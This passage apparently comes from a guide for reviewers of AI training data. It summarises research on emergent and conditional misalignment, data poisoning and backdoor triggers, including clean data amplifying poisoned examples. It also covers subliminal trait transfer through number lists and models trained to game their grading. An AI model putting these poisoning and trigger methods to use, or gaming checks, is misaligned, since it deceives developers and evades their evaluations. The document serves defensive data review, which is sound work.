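A developer may point to a few hundred fine-tuning examples of good conduct as evidence that a model is safe. The reviewer should ask for results from situations very unlike those examples. They should do the same when the examples are bad, since nobody can yet tell from a dataset alone how broadly it will change a model's behavior.

### Previewing the effect of a set

A simple test can give an early indication, before any training, of how a fine-tuning set will change behavior. Graham and colleagues put five examples from a fine-tuning set about economics into the original model's instructions, presented them as samples of how it should respond, and asked it about economics and unrelated subjects. On economics, this reproduced most of the shift that fine-tuning caused. On other subjects, it usually shifted the model's answers in the same direction as fine-tuning, but fine-tuning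 shifted them further.

A reviewer can do this in an afternoon with any model that accepts instructions, repeating it with different examples because any five may not be typical. A shift on unrelated questions is a good reason to examine the set more closely. Finding no shift is only weak reassurance, because some shifts appeared only after fine-tuning, and the method did not reproduce the broad misalignment caused by insecure code.

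The reviewer can also read a sample of 50 or so examples together and describe the sort of person who would give all those answers. If the description is "a careful programmer", there is little to follow up. If it is "someone who hides risks from customers" or "a partisan", the reviewer has a specific behavior to test for, even if each answer would pass review on its own.

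## Finding out what added clean data does

Developers who find bad examples in a fine-tuning set can rarely be sure they have found them all. The easy remedy is to add good examples, either by mixing them into the set or by training on them afterward. This mixing often happens unintentionally, because a supplier's batch of a few thousand examples usually goes into a much larger mixture. In most of the backdoor experiments described earlier, extra clean data made little difference to how well a trigger worked. But it has a large effect on emergent misalignment, and at first sight the effect is good.

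### Repair with a few good examples

Wang and colleagues made a GPT-4o model misaligned by fine-tuning it on 6,000 insecure-code examples, then fine-tuned it again on secure code. After 35 updates, on about 120 examples, only one answer still counted as misaligned, and it was ambiguous. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned, even though the bad data had been code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that 40 good examples sharply reduced misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B.

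A developer can therefore suppress the broad behavior with little effort, but this may not remove everything the model learned. On a wider set of tests, the OpenAI team found that every kind of misbehavior it measured declined, though some remained above their original level after 180 updates. The model repaired with health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. *An Emergent Mirage* adds that a repaired model can become misaligned again if it trains on more bad data.

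Measurements inside the model also suggest that a test can miss changes caused by bad data. When Wang and colleagues mixed bad examples into good ones, the "toxic persona" feature was already much more active at 5% bad data, while the misalignment score was still zero.

### Misalignment behind a cue

In April 2026, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues showed in *Conditional misalignment* that the usual test questions can miss misalignment that a model still has. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat answers, then asked the models the eight open-ended questions from the original research on emergent misalignment. They also asked the same questions with a harmless instruction to put the answer inside a Python template, which resembles the format of the insecure-code examples.

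| Insecure code in the set | Model | Misaligned answers, ordinary questions | Misaligned answers, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

This is conditional misalignment, as in the Hitler experiment, but it is still broad. When the cue was present, the models gave harmful advice and endorsed extreme views on subjects unrelated to code.

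Adding clean data made results on ordinary questions look good, but it did much less for answers in the Python format. For GPT-4o, cutting insecure code from 90% of the training set to 20% lowered the rate of misaligned answers in that format by less than three percentage points. Models trained on a mixture with 5% insecure code still gave misaligned answers there. OpenAI's mixing experiment used only ordinary questions, so reviewers shouldn't treat its 75% threshold for insecure code as a safety margin.

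A tester needs to know, or suspect, that the bad data involved code, but doesn't have to guess the exact format. Misalignment also rose when the team put the questions into a web-application template and, to a lesser extent, when it added a note that the user was a professional Python programmer.

The cue can also be a topic. Dubiński and colleagues built sets of recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. They trained GPT-4o on a set in which 20% of the recipes were for fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a remark about being bored on a trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the trip was for fishing. When asked how to make money quickly, it gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time if the question mentioned the maritime industry and none otherwise. It did as well as the original GPT-4o on a standard test of truthfulness.

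Clean data confined the misaligned behavior less well in GPT-4.1. Even with only 10% fish recipes, the model gave some misaligned answers to questions unrelated to the sea. How well clean data confines the behavior depends on the model, so a developer can't assume that answers to ordinary questions will always be free of misalignment.

### Clean training after the bad data

The team also tried the repair that OpenAI had found effective, fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on up to 10,000 helpful chat examples. After all 10,000, the rate of misaligned answers to ordinary questions was close to zero, but with the Python format it was 0.41%, about ten times as high. Those misaligned answers came from two of the eight questions. Clean data from another source gave the same pattern. DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model, remained conditionally misaligned after about 43,000 clean examples.

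A rate of 0.41% is still far below 22.3%. The 20% mixture had four clean examples for every insecure one, whereas here there were fewer than two, so the order of training may matter more than the ratio. The two experiments differed in other ways, so this comparison is rough, but it agrees with OpenAI's advice to prioritize checking the data used near the end of training. A reviewer should ask whether the clean data was mixed in with the bad data or came after it, because a table of the combined set would look the same either way.

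### Instructions that excuse bad examples

Some developers leave the bad examples in and add an instruction that asks for the bad behavior, hoping the model will then behave badly only when told to. This method is called inoculation prompting, and Anthropic has used it in training its Claude models. It works on ordinary questions, but the instruction can become a cue for the bad behavior.

Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction to give wrong answers. When they tested the model on unrelated questions with the same instruction, 21.6% of its answers were misaligned if another model had written the training answers and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. In other experiments, instructions that only shared a few words with the original, or meant the opposite, also triggered misaligned answers. Including written reasoning in the training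 data reduced the misalignment but did not eliminate it.

They also retested the training data in which users ask for insecure code for teaching, which had seemed harmless in the original research. A GPT-4.1 model trained on this data gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the questions came with a similar classroom explanation. For GPT-4o, the figure was only 0.3%. A good reason in the prompt reduces the risk from a training example, but reviewers shouldn't assume it removes the risk.

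### Whether clean data creates the condition

One explanation is that the contrast between good and bad examples teaches the model when to misbehave. Saxena (2026) tested this in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* by training three open models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, only on harmful medical advice. Every training prompt included the same formatting instruction. The models gave misaligned answers 12.2% to 22.8% of the time when test questions included the instruction, and 0.0% to 1.0% when they didn't. Adding clean medical data made little difference. Rewording the instruction roughly halved the rate in one model but did not bring it near zero.

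So a cue shared by all the bad examples can confine misalignment without any clean data. The cue worked less well with risky financial advice, where 6.25% to 16.25% of answers were misaligned even without it. Saxena suggests that financial ideas such as risk and return are too common in general text for the model to keep the bad advice separate.

Training settings such as the learning rate also matter. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on risky financial advice without any clean data, using an instruction to be malicious. At a low learning rate, the model gave misaligned answers 53.4% of the time when given the instruction and 11.3% of the time without it. At a higher learning rate, training with the instruction no longer reduced misaligned answers to ordinary prompts.

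They then added clean data at the higher rate, with and without the instruction on the bad examples:

| Bad examples | Instruction on bad examples | Clean examples | Misaligned without the instruction | Misaligned with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | no | none | 19.0–25.0% | not tested |
| 1,500 | no | 30,000 | 3.4–6.4% | not tested |
| 1,500 | yes | 30,000 | 3.3–5.4% | 49.4–54.2% |

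The original model scored 4.8%, so the clean data brought the rate on ordinary prompts back to normal in both cases. But when every bad example had the same distinctive instruction, about half of the answers to prompts with that instruction were misaligned. The result in the middle row is reassuring but limited, because the test questions were general and the subject of finance could itself be a cue for misaligned answers.

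If models learn to associate misconduct with a context, then clean examples in the same context should help. *ContextLift* (2026) tests such a remedy, adding copies of safety examples that include a sentence of context from the fine-tuning data. Without that sentence, the copies left 22.1% to 59.1% of cued answers misaligned in three settings, no better than generic safety data. With it, misalignment fell sharply, though the models still gave bad advice on the subject where they had learned to give it. A reviewer who is told that a developer "added 20% safety data" therefore also needs to know whether any of that data looked like the suspicious examples.

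### Clean data that makes poison work

In the experiments so far, the bad examples had some effect on their own, and clean data reduced or confined it. In November 2026, Clarke and colleagues reported poisoned examples that had no effect until the team added clean ones. They call this homeopathic learning, after the discredited idea that dilution makes a remedy stronger.

Their main experiment uses the number lists mentioned earlier. The copy of Qwen3-8B instructed to answer in German wrote its lists for a user with a certain name, and a copy without that instruction wrote the clean lists for users with other names or no name. A filter kept only plain lists of integers. Passing a trait through such data is called subliminal learning.

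After training on only the 5,000 poisoned lists, a fresh copy of the model never answered everyday questions in German. After training on those lists plus the 100,000 clean ones, the model answered in German 72.0% of the time when the prompt contained the name, and never otherwise.

In another series of runs, the team kept the total at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share. The model never answered in German when the lists were all clean or all poisoned. The rate of German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, although a second set of runs at that share gave only 36.7%. A reviewer who tested only the poisoned lists, assuming that was the worst case, would have seen no German answers and might have judged the data safe.

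When the team deleted the name from the training prompts in nine versions of the experiment, the share of German answers fell to zero in all nine, including versions where it had exceeded 90%.

### Longer training as an explanation

Adding 100,000 examples also lengthens training, which might itself have made the poisoning work. To check this, Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for 8,210 updates, as many as for the largest mixture. The model never answered in German. They also trained it on 100,000 different poisoned lists for 7,820 updates. At most 4.0% of answers were in German, and German answers were about as common with unfamiliar names as with the trigger.

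These controls are convincing for the largest mixture, but the team didn't run them for the smaller ones. Repeating the training examples doesn't explain the effect either, since a model trained once on each of 50,000 poisoned and 1,000,000 clean lists answered in German 84.0% of the time.

### Bird names, cheating and handwritten digits

The team looked for the same pattern in tasks where the training answers openly show something unusual:

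| Experiment | Behavior measured | Poisoned examples only | With clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists, Qwen3-8B | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Bird names, Qwen3-8B | Answers like someone in the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Cheating on tasks, Qwen3-8B | Misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Digit classifier | Labels other digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The bird-name experiment used the outdated bird names that had given GPT-4.1 a Victorian persona. In 600 poisoned examples, a user with the trigger name received one of these bird names. In up to 20,000 clean examples, other users received bird names from the same book that are still current. The persona became common with users who had the trigger name and remained rare with other users.

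Extra training doesn't explain this result either. The team trained Gemma 3 4B for the same number of updates on the same total number of examples, but only 100 of them were poisoned. The persona appeared in 7.7% of answers, compared with 77.3% when 600 were poisoned.

The persona percentages are probably too high. Another language model scored the answers, and when the team checked 220 that it had marked as Victorian, they found a coherent persona in only 55.5%. The rest often contained scattered old-fashioned details. These details also appeared only with the trigger name, so the name did change the model's answers, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

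The cheating experiment is closer to a real safety concern. In the poisoned examples, a model gamed its grading after being told that only the grade mattered, which is another use of inoculation prompting. The clean examples were honest answers to similar tasks, with an ordinary instruction to be helpful. Every training set had 970 examples and every run had the same number of updates, so dataset size and length of training can't explain the difference.

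Training on cheating examples alone left the model close to its original misalignment rate of 4.3%. When only 20% of the examples were poisoned, the rate rose to 15.7% under the instruction but stayed at 4.5% under the ordinary instruction. In one answer, the model told a worried relative that button batteries are safe for a child to swallow, although the training data contained nothing like that. The increase is much smaller than in the other experiments, but it came from only 194 poisoned examples, and testing a model trained on the poisoned set alone would hardly have shown a problem.

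In the digit experiment, the effect of adding clean data depended on which digits it showed. A small network trained on images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner and the false label 7, along with correctly labeled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. When the team put the patch on new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network labeled 9.8% of them as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labeled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data raised this to 60.5%. Adding 9,000 more clean images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered it to 6.2%.

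The network's mistakes suggest why. Without the clean images, it also labeled 83.5% of *unpatched* digits from 0 to 4 as 7. Every image with the false label had both a low digit and a patch, and the network had mostly learned to associate the label with the low digit. The clean images paired unpatched low digits with their usual labels, so only the patch distinguished the low digits labeled 7.

### Deriving the formula

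Clarke and colleagues express this idea as a small regression model. Suppose the student model can attach the planted trait to the task, such as continuing a number list, or to the trigger, such as the name. Let T be the amount it attaches to the task and L the amount it attaches to the trigger, with 1 meaning the full trait. Ignoring random noise, training chooses T and L to make this total as small as possible:

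nₚ(1 − T − L)² + q n꜀T² + aT² + cL²

The symbols have these meanings:

- nₚ is the number of poisoned examples. They contain both the task and the trigger, so T and L should add up to 1.
- n꜀ is the number of clean examples. They contain the task but not the trait, so T should be 0.
- q measures how closely the clean examples match the poisoned task, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same prompts without the trigger.
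- a and c measure how strongly training resists attaching the trait to the task and to the trigger. Both are in units of examples. For instance, a has the same effect as that many additional examples of the task without the trait.

The team assumes that c is much larger than a. A name is a small part of a prompt, so attaching a behavior to it takes a larger change to the model than attaching the behavior to the whole task.

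The total is smallest where a slight change in T or L no longer reduces it. Setting both slopes to zero gives

nₚ(1 − T − L) = (a + q n꜀)T = cL

It follows that T = cL/(a + q n꜀) and that 1 − T − L = cL/nₚ. Substituting the first into the second and solving for L gives the published formula:

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q n꜀))

Everyday questions may contain the name but don't ask for a number list, so only L affects the answers. Clean data increases L by making the last term smaller.

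With a = 50, c = 1,500 and q = 1, the formula gives these values:

| Clean examples | L with 5,000 poisoned | L with 500 poisoned | L with 50 poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| 100,000 | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.03 |

For 5,000 poisoned examples, the value without clean data is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 0.03. With 100,000 clean examples, the value is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or about 0.76. If the clean data were unrelated (q = 0), the value would stay at 0.03. With 50 poisoned examples, no amount of clean data helps much, because the c/nₚ term stays at 30.

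The team chose the constants to illustrate the shape of the curves, and L is not a percentage of German answers. The similarity between 0.76 and the measured 72.0% is not evidence for the formula.

The internal activity of two models trained on number lists provides better evidence. The team measured how the original model's activity changes when it is told to answer in German. In a model trained only on poisoned lists, activity had shifted slightly in that direction for every name. In a model trained on the mixture, the shift was about six times as large for the trigger name and nearly absent for the others. One would expect this pattern if clean data makes the model associate the trait with the trigger instead of the task.

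The formula also gets some things wrong. It implies that poison alone will never work, but Gemma 3 4B began to learn the German backdoor from about 50,000 poisoned lists without clean data. It also implies that more clean data can only strengthen the backdoor, yet with 500 poisoned lists, going from 25,000 clean lists to 200,000 nearly eliminated the German answers. With 200,000 clean lists, only about a third of batches contained a poisoned list, and the formula doesn't represent batches. The formula helps explain why clean data can strengthen a backdoor, but a reviewer can't use it to calculate a safe mixture.

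### How far the result extends

Apart from the digit network, Clarke and colleagues tested only two small models, with about 4 and 8 billion parameters, and only in fine-tuning. Nearly all the runs trained a small set of added weights and left the original weights unchanged. When the team trained all of Gemma's weights on number lists, the model learned to answer in German, but the behavior later disappeared in six of nine runs. Nobody has shown the effect in pretraining or in models as large as those that large companies sell.

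The clean data usually had to resemble the poison closely. The model never answered in German when general instructions replaced all the clean number lists, and it almost never adopted the Victorian persona when general instructions replaced the clean bird names. In the cheating experiment, however, one set of general instructions raised misalignment from 6.7% with poison alone to 9.7%. Close matches are common in practice. For example, a supplier's customer-service conversations will probably go into a set with thousands of others.

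The effect also needs a minimum amount of poisoned data, but the earlier figure of about 500 number lists doesn't apply to every case. The effect appeared with 200 poisoned examples in some of the bird-name runs and with 194 in the cheating experiment.

Clarke and colleagues poisoned their data deliberately, but they describe a way the problem could arise by accident. Developers sometimes train one model on the outputs of several specialized models. If the specialist in one field has an unwanted trait, its outputs could act as the poison and the other specialists' outputs as the clean data. The new model might then show the trait only in that field.

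### Clearing a batch and clearing a mixture

Suppose a supplier delivers 5,000 examples, all written with its own prompt template. The developer fine-tunes a test model on them, finds nothing wrong and adds them to 100,000 similar examples from other suppliers. The test is evidence about the batch alone, and it doesn't rule out a problem in the mixture, where the other examples may teach the model to treat the template as a trigger. Testing only the other 100,000 examples wouldn't rule that out either.

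The reviewer should ask for results from a model trained on the whole mixture, including tests with prompts that contain each batch's distinguishing features, such as a template, a recurring name or a source tag. Clarke and colleagues suggest that removing or standardizing those features before mixing might prevent the problem, but they haven't tested this.

This applies even when every batch looks good. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes narrow forms of misalignment that arise from training on well-behaved examples. If the developer later replaces or enlarges the clean part of the mixture, the earlier results no longer apply to the batch, even though its 5,000 examples are unchanged.

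## Looking for rare passages and signals that no reader would notice

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the harmful examples and knew where they were. A web crawl also brings in odd passages that nobody chose, and text written by another model can pass on that model's habits even when readers can't see them in the text. Most of this material has little effect, so a reviewer needs to know how the exceptions differ from the rest.

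### Repetition and memorization

A model has memorized a passage if it can reproduce the passage word for word. Researchers usually test this by giving the model the beginning of a passage from its training data and checking whether it continues exactly. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that the chance of an exact continuation rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies of the passage in the training data. Going from 10 copies to 100 therefore raised the chance about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Larger models memorized more, and longer prompts brought out more of what they had memorized.

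A model can't memorize everything it reads. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), John Morris and colleagues estimated that models like GPT can store about 3.6 bits of information per parameter. For a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens, that gives

13 billion × 3.6 ÷ 260 billion = 0.18 bits per token

Even when a model predicts English well, recording each exact next token takes around 3 bits. The model has room to memorize only a small part of the corpus, most likely the text that is repeated often.

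A. Feder Cooper and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized little of most books they tested but nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel, which people widely quote and copy online. In a follow-up study in January 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced about 77% of that novel almost word for word, though the researchers bypassed no safeguards, so post-training had not removed the memorized text.

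Unlike in the backdoor results, the size of the corpus matters here. For *Hubble* (2025), Johnny Wei and colleagues inserted passages a known number of times into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. Models trained on the larger corpus memorized the same passages less well. A possible but unproven reason is that ordinary text keeps changing the weights involved in recalling an ordinary passage, but rarely changes those involved in a backdoor because hardly any other text contains the trigger.

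A reviewer worried about private or copyrighted text should therefore ask how often passages still recur after the developer removes duplicates, and how often the developer repeats each source on purpose. The share of training tokens doesn't show this repetition, because one page repeated a thousand times can take up the same share as a thousand different pages.

### How often a fact has to appear

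In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues measured how much exposure a model needs to answer questions about a fact, which takes more than reciting a sentence that contains it. For each trivia question, they counted the pretraining documents that mentioned both the answer and the subject of the question. The accuracy of the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM rose from about 25% with 10 such documents to more than 55% with 10,000. They also retrained a smaller model without the relevant documents for some questions, and it did worse on those questions, so the documents were at least part of the cause of the higher accuracy.

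Varied wording also helps models answer questions about what they have read. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on biographies of invented people. Models that saw only one version of each biography could recite it but could hardly answer questions about it, even after fine-tuning on questions about other people. Models that saw each biography in several wordings could answer the questions.

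By these measures, one forum post with a false claim will usually have little effect on the model. The risk is greater when many documents make the same claim in different words, as often happens with health misinformation.

### A thousandth of a percent of medical misinformation

Daniel Alber and colleagues tested that case in a paper published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. According to NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team works, they simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular public training dataset, using false medical text written by AI. They replaced existing text, so the total number of tokens stayed the same. The attack used no trigger, and the researchers wanted to know whether the models would give worse medical information in general.

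TechSpot, a technology news site, reports that the team first replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant information on one of three topics. The resulting models produced more misinformation on that topic and more harmful content about other areas of medicine. The team then reduced the amount to 0.001% of all training tokens, or about 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation in a corpus of 100 billion tokens.

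At that level, harmful completions increased by 4.8%, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of the field. TechSpot reports that over 7% of answers contained incorrect information. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, since the first is an increase and the second is a rate. The prompts were adversarial, according to the review, so neither figure is an estimate of how often a patient with an ordinary question would get a harmful answer.

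Standard medical benchmarks did not detect the problem, because the altered models scored as well as the unaltered ones. Checking the models' answers against a database of known relationships between drugs, diseases and other medical concepts caught 91.9% of harmful content, and 81.3% of what this check flagged was harmful.

Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on Llama 2, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens, would need 40,000 articles. They scaled the number of articles in proportion to the size of the corpus, which assumes that the effect depends on the articles' share of the training data. The estimate may be about right if false claims behave like the passages in *Hubble*, but far fewer articles would be enough if they behave like the gibberish backdoor.

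### Accidental patterns in post-training data

Developers can also teach a model something unintended with data they wrote or selected themselves. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in Tülu 3, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built from Llama 3.1. The institute released all the post-training data, so the researchers could compare the model's odd behavior with the examples that might have caused it.

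About 220 of the 940,000 fine-tuning prompts, or 0.02%, taught Tülu 3 that the Allen Institute had made it. The model sometimes credited the institute with other companies' models too. About 250 other prompts were questions about when someone had invented a thing they did not invent, with answers that corrected the mistake. Tülu 3 learned to make these corrections, but it also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

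Each answer in the invention examples was fine on its own, but questions worded that way were almost always followed by a denial, so the model could learn to deny the claim without checking it. When Murray and colleagues trained models with fewer of these examples, or added true claims about inventions with correct answers, the models rejected fewer true facts and still rejected false ones more than 90% of the time. The 250 prompts belonged to a dataset of about 11,000 that taught the model to push back against users. Models trained without the rest of that dataset also contradicted true facts less often.

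Some other patterns came from formatting. One mathematics dataset made up 6.8% of the fine-tuning mix. LaTeX, a notation for typesetting equations, appeared in 23% of its prompts, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics sets. In 65% of this dataset's answers, the assistant used a Python tool that Tülu 3 doesn't have. When the researchers added LaTeX to ordinary problems without changing their meaning, the model wrote code for this tool 50% more often, sometimes made up the tool's output, and got more answers wrong. This behavior persisted through preference training and reinforcement learning on mathematics.

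Similar behavior appeared in commercial models from late 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, said this was incorrect, then gave 13 as the right answer. An automated search found inappropriate contradictions, refusals or computer code in every commercial model the team tried. The search was designed to find failures, so its success rates don't show how common they are in normal use. But most kinds of failure persisted when the team reworded the prompts and repeated them, occurring in tens of percent of answers. The developers of these models have not released their data, so outsiders can't confirm that the cause is the same as in Tülu 3.

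Dubiński and colleagues think these results support their concern that uneven formatting can tie bad behavior to a particular kind of prompt. A reviewer of a fine-tuning set could ask for a table that counts the types of response for each prompt format. If nearly all the prompts in one format get the same type of response, the developer should add examples in that format with other responses.

### Text about AI in pretraining

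Web pages also contain a great deal about AI, from safety research to films in which machines turn on people. A model that learns from them how an AI is expected to act may act that way itself. Besides their experiments with synthetic stories, Tice and colleagues trained a model on web text from which they had removed most discussion of AI, along with negative stories about other intelligent nonhuman characters. Before post-training, this model chose the harmful action 31% of the time, compared with 45% for the model trained on unfiltered text.

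That difference came from removing a lot of text. The filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, so the result doesn't show how a few unusual pages affect a model. The synthetic stories were also a large body of text, about 5.5 billion tokens. Even so, the stories about misbehaving AI made the model worse only on questions about the situations they described. The rate of harmful choices stayed at 40% on questions from a textbook, which had no matching stories.

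OpenAI's follow-up, described earlier, also included a model trained on neither kind of story. On a varied set of chat tests, that model did no better than the models trained on either kind. The OpenAI team suggests that the documents may have helped by making alignment a more prominent topic for the model, whatever the AI in the story did. None of these models had safety training, so the result may differ in a finished product.

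Documents may influence what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing the principles the models were supposed to follow. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which principles the earlier documents described.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that a few fine-tuning examples can override what a model learned from a much larger set of documents. They invented a world in which an AI assigns ships to trade routes. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about a charter of fair rules, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter also made the most money. In later tests where the two conflicted, the model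 followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2%) with ones that favored profit over the charter, this fell to 13%.

Those 164 examples had a large effect partly because the other 8,028 were neutral. A model pursuing profit would have made the same choices in all of the neutral examples, so every example that distinguished the two motives favored profit. The 2% figure is misleading because it makes the profit examples look outnumbered, though none of the others opposed them. Ordinary conversation wouldn't have revealed the change, because both versions of the model described the charter accurately and endorsed it about equally often.

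Even a large amount of text can fail to change a model's behavior. The smallest model tested, with 4 billion parameters, behaved the same no matter how many of these documents it was trained on, up to 50 million tokens.

### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

Unlike the text discussed so far in this section, the number lists that taught a model to answer in German did not mention the subject they affected. Alex Cloud and colleagues first described this effect, subliminal learning, in 2025 and published their study in *Nature* in 2026. They instructed a model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They deleted every answer that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. The student, GPT-4.1 nano, named the owl as its favorite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than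 60% of the time afterward.

Cloud and colleagues saw little transfer between models with different starting weights, and they have a mathematical argument for why the starting point matters. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights and training then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount d. Let J be the matrix that gives the effect of small weight changes on the model's outputs for some set of prompts. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

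s = ηJᵀJd

where η is the learning rate. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

d · s = η‖Jd‖²

This can't be negative, whatever the prompts are about. So a student imitating number lists moves at least slightly in the direction that gave the teacher its trait, unless the trait has no effect on the lists. If the student starts from different weights, its J is different and the argument fails. The derivation covers only one small step, and it doesn't show that the student will move far enough to change its favorite animal. It also applies only loosely to the owl experiment, because the teacher's preference there came from an instruction and not from a change in its weights.

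Later work has weakened the requirement for a shared starting model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested many pairs of small models that had not been post-trained. They counted how often a student became more likely to name the teacher's favorite animal than every control student, which had learned from a teacher without that preference.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs, percentage points |
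|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and corpus | 37% | 2.5 |

Transfer through numbers therefore doesn't require the teacher and student to share a starting model, but it is much stronger when they do. In Pythia, the largest effects between different models often came after the student had trained for so long that it had become worse at ordinary text.

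The fine-tuning method also matters, and researchers disagree about why. Most of these experiments use LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also usually faded when the instructions at the start of a test prompt differed from those used in training. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, agree that LoRA strengthens transfer but dispute that it is the cause. With 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that favored cats, a student named the cat 87% of the time after training the smallest possible set of added weights, and 3% of the time after training all the weights. The effect also grew with more lists and with other methods of limiting how far training moves the weights. Full fine-tuning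 could pass on the preference but needed far more data. Tang and colleagues also got transfer with full fine-tuning in a small model, so the effect does not seem to be purely an artifact of LoRA.

Mixing in other data can stop the hidden preference from being transferred. Simon Schrodi and colleagues found that transfer almost disappeared when 25% of the number lists came from a teacher without the preference, according to a review by Clarke and colleagues. A reviewer can't rely on this remedy if the biased lists share a cue, such as a user's name, because clean data can then strengthen the preference.

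### Reviewing data written by other models

Developers now use models to write much of their fine-tuning data. Few of them use lists of numbers, but the effect also occurs with other data. Feng and colleagues also studied answers to everyday instructions, written by a teacher told to favor something such as the United Kingdom. Students still picked up the preference after a filter removed answers that mentioned it or seemed even subtly to favor it. The signal may be partly visible in this case, since later work found that people and language models could often identify the preference by reading the data. That may explain why the preference also passes between unrelated models.

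The effect also appears in models that work with images. In one test in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a teacher model biased toward one animal produced numbers for an unrelated visual task. A student trained on those numbers chose that animal 40.4% of the time, compared with 30.5% for a control student.

Some methods train a student model to copy a teacher without the teacher writing any text. Tang and colleagues had the student write its own continuations of web text while the teacher supplied a probability for every possible next token. Preferences passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. A few hundred distinct passages, each reused several times, gave about 90% of the effect of 20,000. A reviewer reading those passages would find only harmless text written by the student.

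For data like this, where it came from is more informative than what it contains. The European form asks which models generated synthetic data, and a reviewer should also find out:

- whether the teacher and student came from the same base model
- what instructions or fine-tuning the teacher had when it wrote the data
- how many examples came from each teacher
- whether the developer trained all the student's weights or a small added set

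If the teacher is an earlier version of the student, reviewing the data includes testing the teacher's behavior. Most experiments here involve favorite animals and small models, so they don't show how likely a harmful trait is to spread in a commercial product.

### What makes rare text matter

Repetition has a well-established effect on memorization and on learning facts. Researchers have varied the number of copies directly, with consistent results across many models. However, nobody has found a minimum number of copies that applies generally, and changing a model's behavior may take a different number than getting it to recite a passage.

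Fine-tuning experiments provide good support for the role of consistency. The invention prompts and the ship-assignment examples had large effects because hardly anything in the data contradicted them, and adding contrary examples weakened the effect of the invention prompts. The evidence from pretraining is more limited, since most studies vary the amount of text and not how consistent it is.

The evidence on when data matters most in training is less settled. In *Hubble*, models could forget passages that appeared only early in pretraining. When Tice and colleagues added stories about well-behaved AI only in the last 1% of base training, the finished model chose the harmful action 15.2% of the time. Adding stories throughout base training took about 11 times as much text and gave a rate of 13.2%. Late text seems to have more effect per word, so a reviewer with limited time should start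 with the last stages. But the habits Tülu 3 learned in fine-tuning persisted through later training, so early data isn't necessarily harmless.

How well new text fits what a model already knows is the least understood of the four, partly because it can work in opposite directions. A model may take on a familiar persona from a few examples, as in the bird-name experiment, but surprising text can also affect unrelated answers more than expected text does. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025), Chen Sun and colleagues trained models on 1,320 short texts, many of them bizarre, and checked whether key words from each text turned up in unrelated answers. The less probable a key word had been before training, the more it tended to turn up. A developer can measure that probability in advance, so it could help reviewers decide which odd passages to read first, but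 nobody has shown that it predicts broader changes such as misalignment.

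## Recording who could have written each part of the data

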